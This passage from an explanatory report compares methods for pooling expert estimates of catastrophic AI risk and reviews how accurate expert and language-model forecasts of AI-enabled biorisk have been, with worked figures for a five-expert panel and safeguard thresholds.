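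Carvalho and Larson weight experts' opinions by how close they are to each other. Their method repeatedly moves each opinion towards the others, most strongly towards the closest ones, until all are the same. If three experts give probabilities of 90%, 5% and 20%, the plain average is about 38%, while their method gives about 32%. The first expert loses influence because their estimate is far from the other two, although this is not evidence that the estimate is wrong. The method would reduce E's influence on the panel's result for the same reason.

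### Averaging the best estimates

The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p). With n experts, the pooled odds are:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The pooled probability is then o / (1 + o). For the panel, o is the fifth root of the product of the odds, or about 0.0048, which gives a pooled probability of 0.48%.

The geometric mean depends on the ratios between estimates. E's estimate is 50 times A's, but estimates that are lower by a large factor can offset it. E dominates the arithmetic mean because that average depends on differences in percentage points.

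An expert who gives a very low probability can strongly affect the geometric mean of odds, just as E strongly affects the arithmetic mean. If A lowered their estimate from 0.1% to one in a million, the geometric mean of odds would fall from 0.48% to 0.12%, while the arithmetic mean would barely move, from 1.28% to 1.26%. If A said zero, the geometric mean would put the probability of a disaster at zero, whatever the others said. Similarly, an answer of 100% would make the result 100%, and if one expert said 0% and another said 100%, the formula would be undefined.

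The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* changed survey answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99% so that they could be converted to odds. As a result, a respondent who had written 99.9% counted as more certain than one who had written 100%.

The median allows neither a veto nor a single expert's domination, but it also ignores most of what the experts said.

### Combining full distributions

When the experts give full distributions, analysts can combine them with three main formulas. In these formulas, fᵢ(r) is expert i's probability density at risk r, or how much probability the expert places near that value. Qᵢ(u) is expert i's percentile u, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

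Linear pool: f(r) = w₁f₁(r) + … + wₙfₙ(r)

Logarithmic pool: f(r) = k × f₁(r)^w₁ × … × fₙ(r)^wₙ

Quantile averaging: Q(u) = w₁Q₁(u) + … + wₙQₙ(u)

The constant k makes the total probability equal 1. The table shows the results for the panel with equal weights.

| Method | 50th percentile | 95th percentile | Mean | Probability that the risk exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | about 0.39% | about 10% | 2.1% | 31% |
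| Logarithmic pool | 0.47% | 2.4% | 0.77% | 22% |
| Quantile averaging | 1.28% | 6.4% | 2.1% | 60% |

With a limit of 10% on the exceedance probability, all three methods trigger the safeguards. The logarithmic pool leaves them off if the limit is 25%, or if the developer instead compares the mean with the 1% threshold.

Of the three methods, only the linear pool, which produced the panel's combined figures earlier, preserves the experts' disagreement. It is equivalent to picking an expert at random and then drawing a value from that expert's distribution, so its variance is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance between their means. On a logarithmic scale, these two parts are about 0.96 and 1.84, so about two thirds of the pooled variance comes from disagreement. E's high values keep a fifth of the total probability, which is why the 95th percentile is as high as 10%.

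The logarithmic pool instead averages the logarithms of the experts' distributions. On a logarithmic scale each distribution is a bell curve, and the logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola. The five parabolas have the same width, so their average is another parabola of that width, centred on the average of their positions. The pooled distribution is therefore a lognormal with a median of 0.47% and a 95th percentile five times higher. The developer would have got the same distribution if all five experts had given a median of 0.47%, so the pooled distribution does not reflect the disagreement between A and E.

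With the logarithmic pool, a single expert can also rule out an outcome that the others consider possible. If A were certain that the risk was not above 1%, the logarithmic pool would put the exceedance probability at zero, while the linear pool would still put it at about 30%.

Quantile averaging takes the average of the five experts' 5th percentiles, the average of their medians, and so on. This also gives a distribution no wider, in relative terms, than a single expert's, but E's high estimates shift it upwards. The pooled probability that the risk exceeds 1% is 60%, even though E is the only expert who thinks this is more likely than not. On this panel, averaging the logarithms of the percentiles instead would give the same result as the logarithmic pool. A developer that says it "averaged the experts' percentiles" therefore has to say whether it averaged the values themselves or their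 logarithms.

The result can also depend on whether analysts pool the experts' full distributions or ask each expert only for the probability that the risk exceeds 1% and pool the five answers. The arithmetic mean of those answers is 31%, the same as the linear pool of the full distributions. The geometric mean of odds gives 19%, while the logarithmic pool of the full distributions gives 22%. With a limit of 20%, those last two figures lead to opposite decisions.

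### Which rule suits which situation

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, argue that none of these formulas is correct in general, and that the right one depends on what the experts' numbers represent and how their sources are related. For each formula, they describe situations in which it gives exactly the right probability, check this with simulations, and measure how much worse the results are when it is used in the wrong situation.

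Averaging gives exactly the right probability when the reports describe alternative cases, only one of which is real, and each case is equally likely. For example, someone might ask about "Cambridge" without saying whether they mean the English city or the American one. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of the English city and an 80% chance of being true of the American one, and the person is equally likely to mean either, the claim has a 55% chance of being true. For averaging to be exact for the panel, each of the five experts would have to be describing a different case, and each case would need a one in five chance of being the real one.

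Multiplying is exact when each expert has independent evidence about the same case. Two experts who start from even odds and each reach 80% on separate evidence should together reach 94%, because each has found something the other didn't know. When the starting probability isn't 50%, analysts must divide out the extra copies of it:

pooled odds = (o₁ × … × oₙ) / (starting odds)^(n−1)

With the panel's five experts instead of two, the result of this formula depends heavily on the starting probability. If all five started from 0.5%, the pooled risk would be about 0.4%. If they started from 0.2%, the same estimates would give about 14%, because D and E would have found strong evidence of danger. If they started from 1%, four of the five would have found evidence of safety, and the pooled risk would be about 0.025%. Few experts could say which of these starting probabilities they used.

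The geometric mean is exact in narrower circumstances, such as when all the experts draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. Their reports would then be identical, but the panel's reports differ. The geometric mean is also exact when two independent experts each overstate the evidence by doubling the logarithm of the odds.

The logarithmic pool of full distributions is also useful when nobody knows how much the evidence behind them overlaps, because it avoids counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a model fails 12 of 20 tasks in one evaluation run and 18 of 20 in another. Pooling the two resulting distributions logarithmically gives what an analyst would conclude from 15 failures in 20 tasks. Multiplying them gives the conclusion from 30 failures in 40, which is right only if the two runs used different tasks.

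Experts may not even be estimating the same thing. If A had considered only one route to disaster and E a different one, the developer should not average their numbers at all. It would need the probability that at least one of the disasters happens. For five separate, independent routes, that is:

1 − (0.999 × 0.998 × 0.997 × 0.992 × 0.95) ≈ 6.3%

This is about five times the arithmetic mean. The discussion stage of IDEA or SHELF should reveal such a misunderstanding, but a questionnaire might not.

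Tammet and colleagues used betting as one measure of how much it costs to combine probabilities with the wrong rule. When two sources had independent evidence, a bettor who averaged their probabilities had about 1/478 as much money after 100 even-odds bets as one who multiplied their odds. When only one of two alternatives was real, multiplying was the worse rule.

They also considered a decision like a safeguard trigger, in which a system sends an answer for human review if the pooled probability of a fault is higher than the cost of review as a share of the loss it would prevent. When review costs 50% of that loss, averaging, the geometric mean and multiplying all lead to the same decisions. At 20%, with independent evidence, averaging led to an avoidable cost of 0.182 per decision, compared with a minimum of 0.165. A test that counts only whether forecasts fell on the right side of 50%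 can therefore make the choice of rule look harmless, and developers' limits for catastrophic risk would be far below 50%.

The main analysis covers two sources whose relationship is known. Real experts partly share their evidence and partly interpret it differently, so none of these situations fits the panel exactly. The linear pool fits best if A and E disagree because they have different theories of how attackers behave. If they share a theory and their answers differ only through careless guesswork, the logarithmic pool is reasonable because it lets the errors cancel out. The experts' written reasons would help the developer decide which description fits the panel better.

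### Extremizing

Forecasters who each know only part of the evidence tend to be cautious, and an average of their forecasts is cautious too. Extremizing corrects this by pushing the average away from the middle:

pooled log-odds = γ × average log-odds

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and γ is a number above 1. Tammet and colleagues cite two 2014 studies, one led by Baron and one by Satopää, in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

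The formula pushes estimates away from 50%, which can be badly wrong for a rare disaster. An expert with little evidence about such an event would stay near some low base rate, so the correction should push away from that rate instead. With γ at 1.5, the formula would lower the panel's geometric mean of odds from 0.48% to about 0.03%. If it pushed away from a base rate of 0.2%, the same γ would raise the estimate to about 0.74%, and a γ of 2 would raise it to 1.1%, enough to trigger the safeguards. The tournaments give developers little guidance on this choice, because most tournament questions are not about events this rare.

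Extremizing is also the wrong correction for overconfident experts. Tammet and colleagues show that if every expert exaggerates the log-odds by the same factor, the analyst should shrink the log-odds by that factor. A developer would need evidence of its experts' calibration to know whether to extremize or shrink their estimates.

### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

The choice between means became the main dispute over *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organization. The essay divided the path to a catastrophe from out-of-control AI into six steps, each conditional on the one before, and asked 42 people for the probability of each step. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe.

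The essay then used the answers to represent the community's uncertainty. A computer picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. Slightly more than half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. One very low answer makes the product small, and the other answers can't offset it, because even the highest possible answer, 100%, leaves the product unchanged.

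The paper concludes that the true risk is more likely than not to be low, and warns that a mean can mislead because it may not describe any typical case. The average number of human legs, for example, is slightly less than two. This is a good reason to look at the whole distribution, but a poor reason to base a decision on the geometric mean.

If a developer thinks a model's yearly risk of causing a disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, the probability of a disaster that year is the arithmetic mean, 5.05%, as in the expected-harm rule. Among 1,000 such models, half with each risk, about 50 disasters would be expected in a year. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 1%, or about ten disasters, so a developer that used it would prepare for a fifth of the expected harm.

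Much of the dispute goes away if the developer separates two steps. The developer first combines the experts' judgements into one distribution for the risk, for which a logarithmic pool may be reasonable, and then takes the arithmetic mean of that distribution as the probability of a disaster. For the panel, this mean is 0.77% with a logarithmic pool and 2.1% with a linear pool. Which pool is better still depends on how the experts are related to each other, but no version of the argument supports using 0.48% as the chance of a disaster if the developer takes the experts' intervals seriously.

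A separate weakness of the essay's simulation is that it draws each step's answer from a different person, which hides the consistent disagreement that SaferAI's models preserve.

### Shared information and the choice of experts

Equal weights treat every expert as an equally good source, but experts read the same papers and often work for the same few organizations. If A, B and C all based their estimates on one study, the panel of five would have only three sources of information. Giving each source a third of the weight, with A, B and C splitting one third between them, would raise the linear pool's exceedance probability from 31% to about 47%.

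Correcting for partial overlap in experts' evidence is difficult. In one simulation by Tammet and colleagues, two sources shared one piece of evidence and each had another of its own. None of the adjustments they tried to the log-odds recovered the right probability, because the best adjustment differed from case to case. To correct for the overlap, analysts would need to know which evidence each expert had used. A developer can at least ask its experts to list their main sources along with their estimates.

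Whoever selects the panel can influence the result without changing any formula. If a company added five experts who agreed with A, the linear pool's exceedance probability would fall from 31% to about 16%, even though nobody had learned anything new about the model. The median best estimate would fall to 0.1%.

Bias can also be unintentional. In the survey for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert gave answers that implied a risk of 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for the whole group. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* suggests that only people who find AI very worrying would invest the time to become expert in it. Staff at AI companies may lean the other way, since someone who thought the work was unacceptably dangerous might not take the job. A panel's makeup also depends on who has the time and interest, because few invited experts agree to take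 part in exercises as demanding as SaferAI's.

An independent body could reduce the problem by choosing experts from several fields and employers before the model's test results are known. It should choose the pooling formula at the same time. A developer that chose the formula after the results were known could defensibly report the panel's average as 0.3%, 0.48% or 1.28%.

### Experts who misreport

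Some experts may have reasons not to say what they believe. Laraki and Varloot mention the US Food and Drug Administration, which follows its advisory committees' recommendations about 70% of the time and has faced several controversies over members' conflicts of interest. Carvalho and Larson note that experts with a reputation to protect may stay close to the expected consensus, while those who still have to build one may overstate outcomes they think others will understate.

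Payments can encourage experts to report honestly when outcomes are observable. Carvalho and Larson discuss the quadratic scoring rule, which pays experts based on their stated probabilities and the outcome, and gives them their highest expected score if they report honestly. The rule offers little help with catastrophic risk, because an expert who believes the risk is 0.3% but reports zero would expect to lose only 0.000018 points on a scale from −1 to 1. Payments to experts would also hardly matter if the disaster happened.

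The pooling formula also determines which lies are effective. An expert who wants the safeguards on can easily raise an arithmetic mean by overstating the risk. The geometric mean of odds is harder to raise, since E would have to claim a risk of about 68% to bring the panel to the 1% threshold. But it is easy to lower, so it favours an expert who wants the safeguards off.

Even an expert who only wants the panel to reach the right answer can have a reason to misreport under the linear pool. Expert D thinks there is a 41% probability that the risk exceeds 1%, but the pool gives 31%. D could raise the pool's figure to 41% by claiming 93%. If the other experts expect this, they have a reason to exaggerate too.

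### Level-strategyproof rules

Laraki and Varloot looked for pooling rules that remove this incentive when a decision depends on a threshold. They call a rule level-strategyproof if, for every possible threshold, an expert can never bring the pooled probability of crossing it closer to their own by misreporting. The experts therefore don't need to know in advance which threshold the regulator will choose.

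The simplest such rule takes the median of the experts' probabilities at each threshold. The panel's probabilities that the risk exceeds 1% are about 1%, 5%, 11%, 41% and 95%, so the pooled probability is 11%. It would still be 11% if D claimed 93% or 100%, or if A claimed zero.

The median rule also protects an exceedance trigger from exaggeration. With a limit of 25%, D believes the safeguards should be on but cannot switch them on by exaggerating. The same is true of any expert who accepts the limit and disagrees with the others only about the facts.

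An expert who rejects the limit can gain by misreporting their belief. Suppose C believes the probability is 11% but privately thinks that anything above 5% is unacceptable. C can claim 100%, which raises the median to D's 41% and triggers the safeguards. This moves the pooled probability away from C's own belief, which the definition of level-strategyproofness allows, but it gets C the desired decision. Level-strategyproofness protects against experts who want the panel to share their view of the risk, but not against those who want a particular decision whatever the risk. A company employee who wants the model released, or a campaigner who wants it stopped, could be in the second group. The median still limits what one such person can do, because their claim can move it no further than the next expert's answer.

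In exchange for this protection, the rule discards information. On the panel, C's answer is the median at every threshold, so the pooled distribution is C's, with a mean of 0.48%. E's concern has no effect on the result, as with the median of the best estimates. This loss is hard to avoid. Laraki and Varloot prove that if a level-strategyproof rule treats experts equally, respects anything they all consider certain, and never rules out a range of values they all consider possible, it must always choose the answer at a fixed rank, such as the median or the most worried expert's. On the panel, following the most worried expert at each threshold would give 95%.

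Another proposed rule gives each expert a share of the pooled distribution. With five experts, it combines their five probabilities with the fixed values 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and takes the median of all nine numbers. For the panel, this gives 40%. The lowest fifth of the pooled distribution comes from A and the highest fifth from E, so every expert contributes. However, the rule may assign no probability to a range of values that every expert considers possible.

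This second rule is much more cautious than the linear pool. Its 95th percentile is 25%, the same as E's, compared with 10% for the linear pool. Its mean is about 4.8%, compared with 2.1%. A developer might accept the extra caution for an exceedance trigger, where the rule's pooled 40% is not far from the linear pool's 31%. The rule would be a poor choice for a trigger based on expected harm, because it more than doubles the estimate and its guarantee covers the probability of crossing a threshold, not the mean.

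## How accurate expert estimates about AI risk have been

Pooling experts' estimates cannot correct the result if all the experts are wrong in the same direction. Nobody can yet check an expert's estimate of the chance of a mass-casualty attack, but experts have also forecast some things that researchers measured soon afterwards. In two of these forecasts, both about biology, the experts erred in opposite directions. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a written test, and they greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory.

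### The virology test

In the 2025 study that produced the 0.3% and 1.5% estimates of epidemic risk, experts and superforecasters also forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Most expected this after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's model o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached another capability on the study's list, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

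Most of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. That expertise may not help much in predicting how fast AI will improve, but the superforecasters made the same mistake.

A developer that had scheduled its safeguards for the forecast date would have been about five years late. Adding a safety margin to the risk estimate might not have helped, since tripling the baseline 0.3% still leaves it below a 1% threshold. But a trigger tied to the test result would have activated the safeguards on time despite the wrong forecast.

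### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks working alone on five laboratory tasks. They had equipment and a goal for each task, but no instructions. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters switched off.

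The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The models may still have helped. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further through the steps of each. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an analysis they had not planned, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

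The trial was also too small to detect a moderate effect on the main measure. Its planners had assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore provides much stronger evidence against very large uplift than against any uplift at all.

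Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not tell when a model was wrong or did not know what to ask next. On one task, the models often gave incorrect technical details. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

The trial may understate or overstate the danger outside the laboratory. One of its organizers, writing for METR (2026), points out that such trials measure people's skill with a model as well as the model's ability, and that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. But the participants started with a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to set up. The trial also provides little evidence about how much AI helps experts.

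### Who forecast the trial best

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before anyone knew them. The table gives the median forecasts for the share of people who would complete the core tasks.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
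|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | between the other two groups | between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Bad luck could explain the error for the internet group. If the true success rate had been 12%, there would still have been about a 9% chance of five or fewer successes among the 76 people. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the AI group, because even if the true rate had been the superforecasters' estimate of 16%, the chance of four or fewer successes among the 77 people would have been only about 0.4%.

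The superforecasters gave the most accurate estimates, and the virologists gave the least accurate ones despite knowing the work best. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Parry and colleagues caution against generalizing from one trial.

The ranking also depends on which quantity matters, and a developer deciding about safeguards needs to know how much AI *increases* the chance of success. Dividing the median forecast with AI by the median without it gives a rough answer. The superforecasters' figures imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third. For the core tasks, the pooled analysis by Hong and colleagues estimated an increase of about a third, with an interval from a 31% fall to a 135% rise. The virologists may therefore have been right about the relative effect of AI but wrong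 about how well novices would do without it. The interval is wide enough that the superforecasters could also have been right about the relative effect.

The forecasters gave percentiles as well as best estimates, and Parry and colleagues scored them on 12 questions. However, the paper does not report how often the results fell within the forecasters' intervals, so it is unclear whether those intervals were the right width. A developer using the forecasters' full distributions would most need to know this.

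### How estimates of outbreak risk changed

Before learning the results, the 77 forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The change was small partly because the trial tested only one of the ways AI could increase the risk.

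The forecasters also said how a future trial of newer models would change their estimates. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%. If half of the AI group succeeded, it would be 1.3%. So even a very alarming trial would raise their median estimate by far fewer percentage points than AI raised the success rate.

Such conditional estimates are useful for setting a trigger in advance, but experts may not stick to them once the condition is met. In the 2025 study, the first panel's median estimate was a yearly risk of 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. o3 had already matched it when the second panel gave a median of 0.3%. The panels had different members and slightly different definitions of an outbreak, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. Perhaps experts thought the test mattered less once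 AI had passed it. A developer with a 1% threshold would have triggered safeguards using the first panel's conditional estimate but not using the second panel's median.

Estimates of outbreak risk were much closer together in the second survey. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because people who have just seen the same result and each other's answers tend to converge whether or not they are right.

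Close agreement between forecasters can be misleading. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the median forecast of the AI group's success rate was 7%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, the result would fall in that range only if exactly five succeeded, which has about an 18% chance of happening even if the true success rate is 7%. The range measures disagreement between forecasters, so a developer that treated it as the forecasters' total uncertainty would be far too confident.

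### Is there a consistent bias?

Experts don't seem to err always in the same direction, so a developer can't correct for their errors by adjusting every estimate the same way. Parry and colleagues remark that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term, which fits the result of the virology test. Forecasts of how much an intervention will help people seem to be too high. *Forecasting Social Science* compares forecasts with results for 66 research projects and finds that forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but that the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger.

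The two biology results fit this pattern. Experts may underestimate how soon AI will reach high test scores and overestimate how much practical help a high score implies. If so, a developer should raise its experts' forecasts of AI scores and lower their forecasts of uplift. But the AI evidence for lowering uplift forecasts comes mainly from one trial of mid-2025 models, and newer models may help novices more.

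The Forecasting Research Institute has scored the participants in its 2022 tournament, in which AI experts' estimates of extinction risk differed widely. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Their short-term record therefore gives a developer little reason to prefer one group's estimate of a distant catastrophe over the other's.

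### When intervals are too narrow

As in seismic hazard studies, experts' intervals may be too narrow, and this can have a large effect on a trigger. Panel member C, for example, has a best estimate of 0.3% and a 90% interval that reaches five times higher. If 90% intervals from experts like C turn out to contain the truth less than 90% of the time, the developer can calculate how much wider the distribution should be, assuming that the experts' best estimates are too high as often as too low and that the lognormal shape still holds.

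| How often the "90%" intervals contain the truth | Factor needed to cover the true 95th percentile | Mean risk | Probability that the risk exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.48% | 11% |
| 80% | 7.9 | 0.66% | 17% |
| 60% | 23 | 1.9% | 26% |

If experts' intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time, the spread should be almost twice as wide, and the mean then crosses the 1% threshold. A fixed margin of 5 would no longer cover the 95th percentile, and the expected-harm rule would give the wrong answer if applied to the original distribution. Overconfidence is therefore a problem for both methods, but a developer with full distributions can at least widen them openly once it has a record of how often its experts' intervals are right.

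There are almost no records of how accurate expert estimates about AI risk have been. Murray and colleagues tried a different check on the nine cybersecurity experts in their ransomware study. One might expect an expert who knows that most colleagues disagree to give a wider range, so they measured the correlation between the width of each expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts hardly adjusted their ranges when their guesses were far from the average. But the check can't show who was right, because the group's average may itself be far from the truth.

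### Does weighting by accuracy help?

Parry and colleagues used the laboratory trial to try a simple version of performance weighting, the approach behind Cooke's method. They picked out the 15 people with the best scores on the 12 questions: ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. This group's median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. After the group learned the results, its median fell to 0.10%.

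The forecasters who were more accurate at predicting the trial still disagreed widely about how dangerous AI is. The middle half of their first estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70.

The weights would also depend on which question the developer used. Weighting people by their accuracy on the laboratory trial favours those who expected AI to give novices little help. Using the virology test instead would favour those who expected rapid progress, and they might give much higher estimates of risk. A developer should therefore use test questions about every part of its risk model, with separate weights for each part if it has enough questions.

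Performance weighting doesn't always change the answer. In a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels, Cooke's weights and equal weights gave similar medians for 2050 under high warming. Scientists can eventually check those forecasts against measured sea levels, but estimates of catastrophic risk are much harder to score. If the yearly risk is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without a disaster is 97%, and if it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore hardly distinguish an accurate expert from one whose estimate was five times too high. Weights based on accuracy can improve estimates of test scores or uplift, but there is no comparable evidence that they improve estimates of rare harms.

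### Language models as simulated experts

Human panels are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing them with simulated experts, as in SaferAI's models of cyberattacks. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) used language models to run a version of the Delphi method, giving each simulated expert a different professional background.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested panels based on language models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the scores of other systems and asked it to estimate the missing one. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by about 5 percentage points on average, while guessing the average score of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

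That is a good result, with two limits that matter for safeguards. The panels did badly when Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems, so they relied heavily on what they already knew about those systems. On one benchmark, they also made their largest errors for systems that outperformed every other system they had seen, which is the situation a developer faces when testing a new frontier model.

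The simulated experts' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The experts gave no confidence level for these ranges, so the figures don't measure calibration exactly, but a developer that treated the ranges as 90% intervals would be overconfident.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts:

| Human study | Where the simulated experts agreed | Where they differed |
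|---|---|---|
| Cybench pilot on malware | GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one human group on average | Claude Opus 4.1 was about 13 points from the same group |
| Ransomware study | Close to the human medians on probabilities | Further apart on numbers of attackers and attempts |
| Sea-level study | Similar lopsided distributions that widened over time | About half the human median for 2050 under high warming |

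In the Cybench pilot, the two human groups differed by about 17 points on average, and GPT-5.1 differed by less than that from the group that expected AI to help attackers more. However, the simulated experts that Murray and colleagues used tended to agree with more conservative humans. Matching one human group is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because a different language model may match the other group.

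The choice of language model also affected the estimates more than the choice of simulated expert. On the ransomware questions, answers differed by 2.4 points between experts on the same model and by 4.8 points between models for the same expert. After the experts saw a summary of the first answers, the difference between experts on the same model fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models hardly changed. Five simulated experts on one model are therefore closer to one source of information than to five. Lorenz and Fritz recommend measuring uncertainty from the first-round answers and the disagreement between models.

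Simulated panels are more useful for finding problems with a question. In the ransomware study, most of the simulated experts misread the question about ransom size, and their written reasoning showed why. Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question and ran it again. GPT-5.1 then stayed within 6% of the human median. Reconvening a human panel to answer a clarified question could take weeks.

Language models have done well in general forecasting contests, but that record may not carry over to estimates of catastrophic misuse. The Forecasting Research Institute claimed in July 2026 that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuously updated forecasting test. Dominus (2026) objects that on questions taken from prediction markets, no human or AI forecaster clearly beat the market price that came with the question, and 442 did worse. Some of the AI models' apparent skill may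 therefore come from the market prices, which a panel estimating catastrophic misuse does not have.

Given these findings, a developer can reasonably use simulated experts for first estimates of the many probabilities in a risk model, but they are a poor guide to the spread around those estimates. Exceedance rules and tail averages depend on the width of the distribution, which simulated panels make too narrow. A margin scaled to that width would also be too small.

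### What a margin can correct

A safety margin always raises the estimate. Experts erred in opposite directions on the virology test and the laboratory trial, so a margin will reduce some errors and enlarge others. The forecasters' medians for the trial implied that AI would raise novices' success rate by 15 percentage points. A developer that doubled this for safety would have expected a 30-point increase, but the trial found no increase in completion of the core tasks.

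Suppose a panel's best estimate of a risk is 0.3%, and this is equally likely to be five times too low or five times too high. The true risk is then either 1.5% or 0.06%, with a mean of 0.78%. Multiplying the estimate by a safety margin of 5 gives 1.5%, which is correct in the first case but 25 times too high in the second. With a 1% threshold, the margin triggers safeguards but the mean does not. A rule that triggers safeguards when there is more than a 10% chance that the risk exceeds the threshold would also trigger them, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1.5%.

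The margin can still be the right choice here, but the reason is that missing a danger may be far worse than restricting a safe model. The developer should correct any known bias in expert estimates directly, in whichever direction the evidence points. If experts make large errors in both directions, the developer should widen the distribution on both sides.

The record so far doesn't show clearly whether expert estimates of AI risk should be raised or lowered overall. AI reached the virology threshold years earlier than experts predicted, which suggests that the danger could arrive sooner than they think. But novices in the trial gained little from a group of models that included the one that reached the threshold, which suggests that reaching it was less dangerous than experts thought. These two errors affect different steps in the same risk model and partly offset each other, but nobody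 has measured by how much. A developer can lower its estimate of how much mid-2025 models helped novices without lowering its estimate of how quickly later models will improve.
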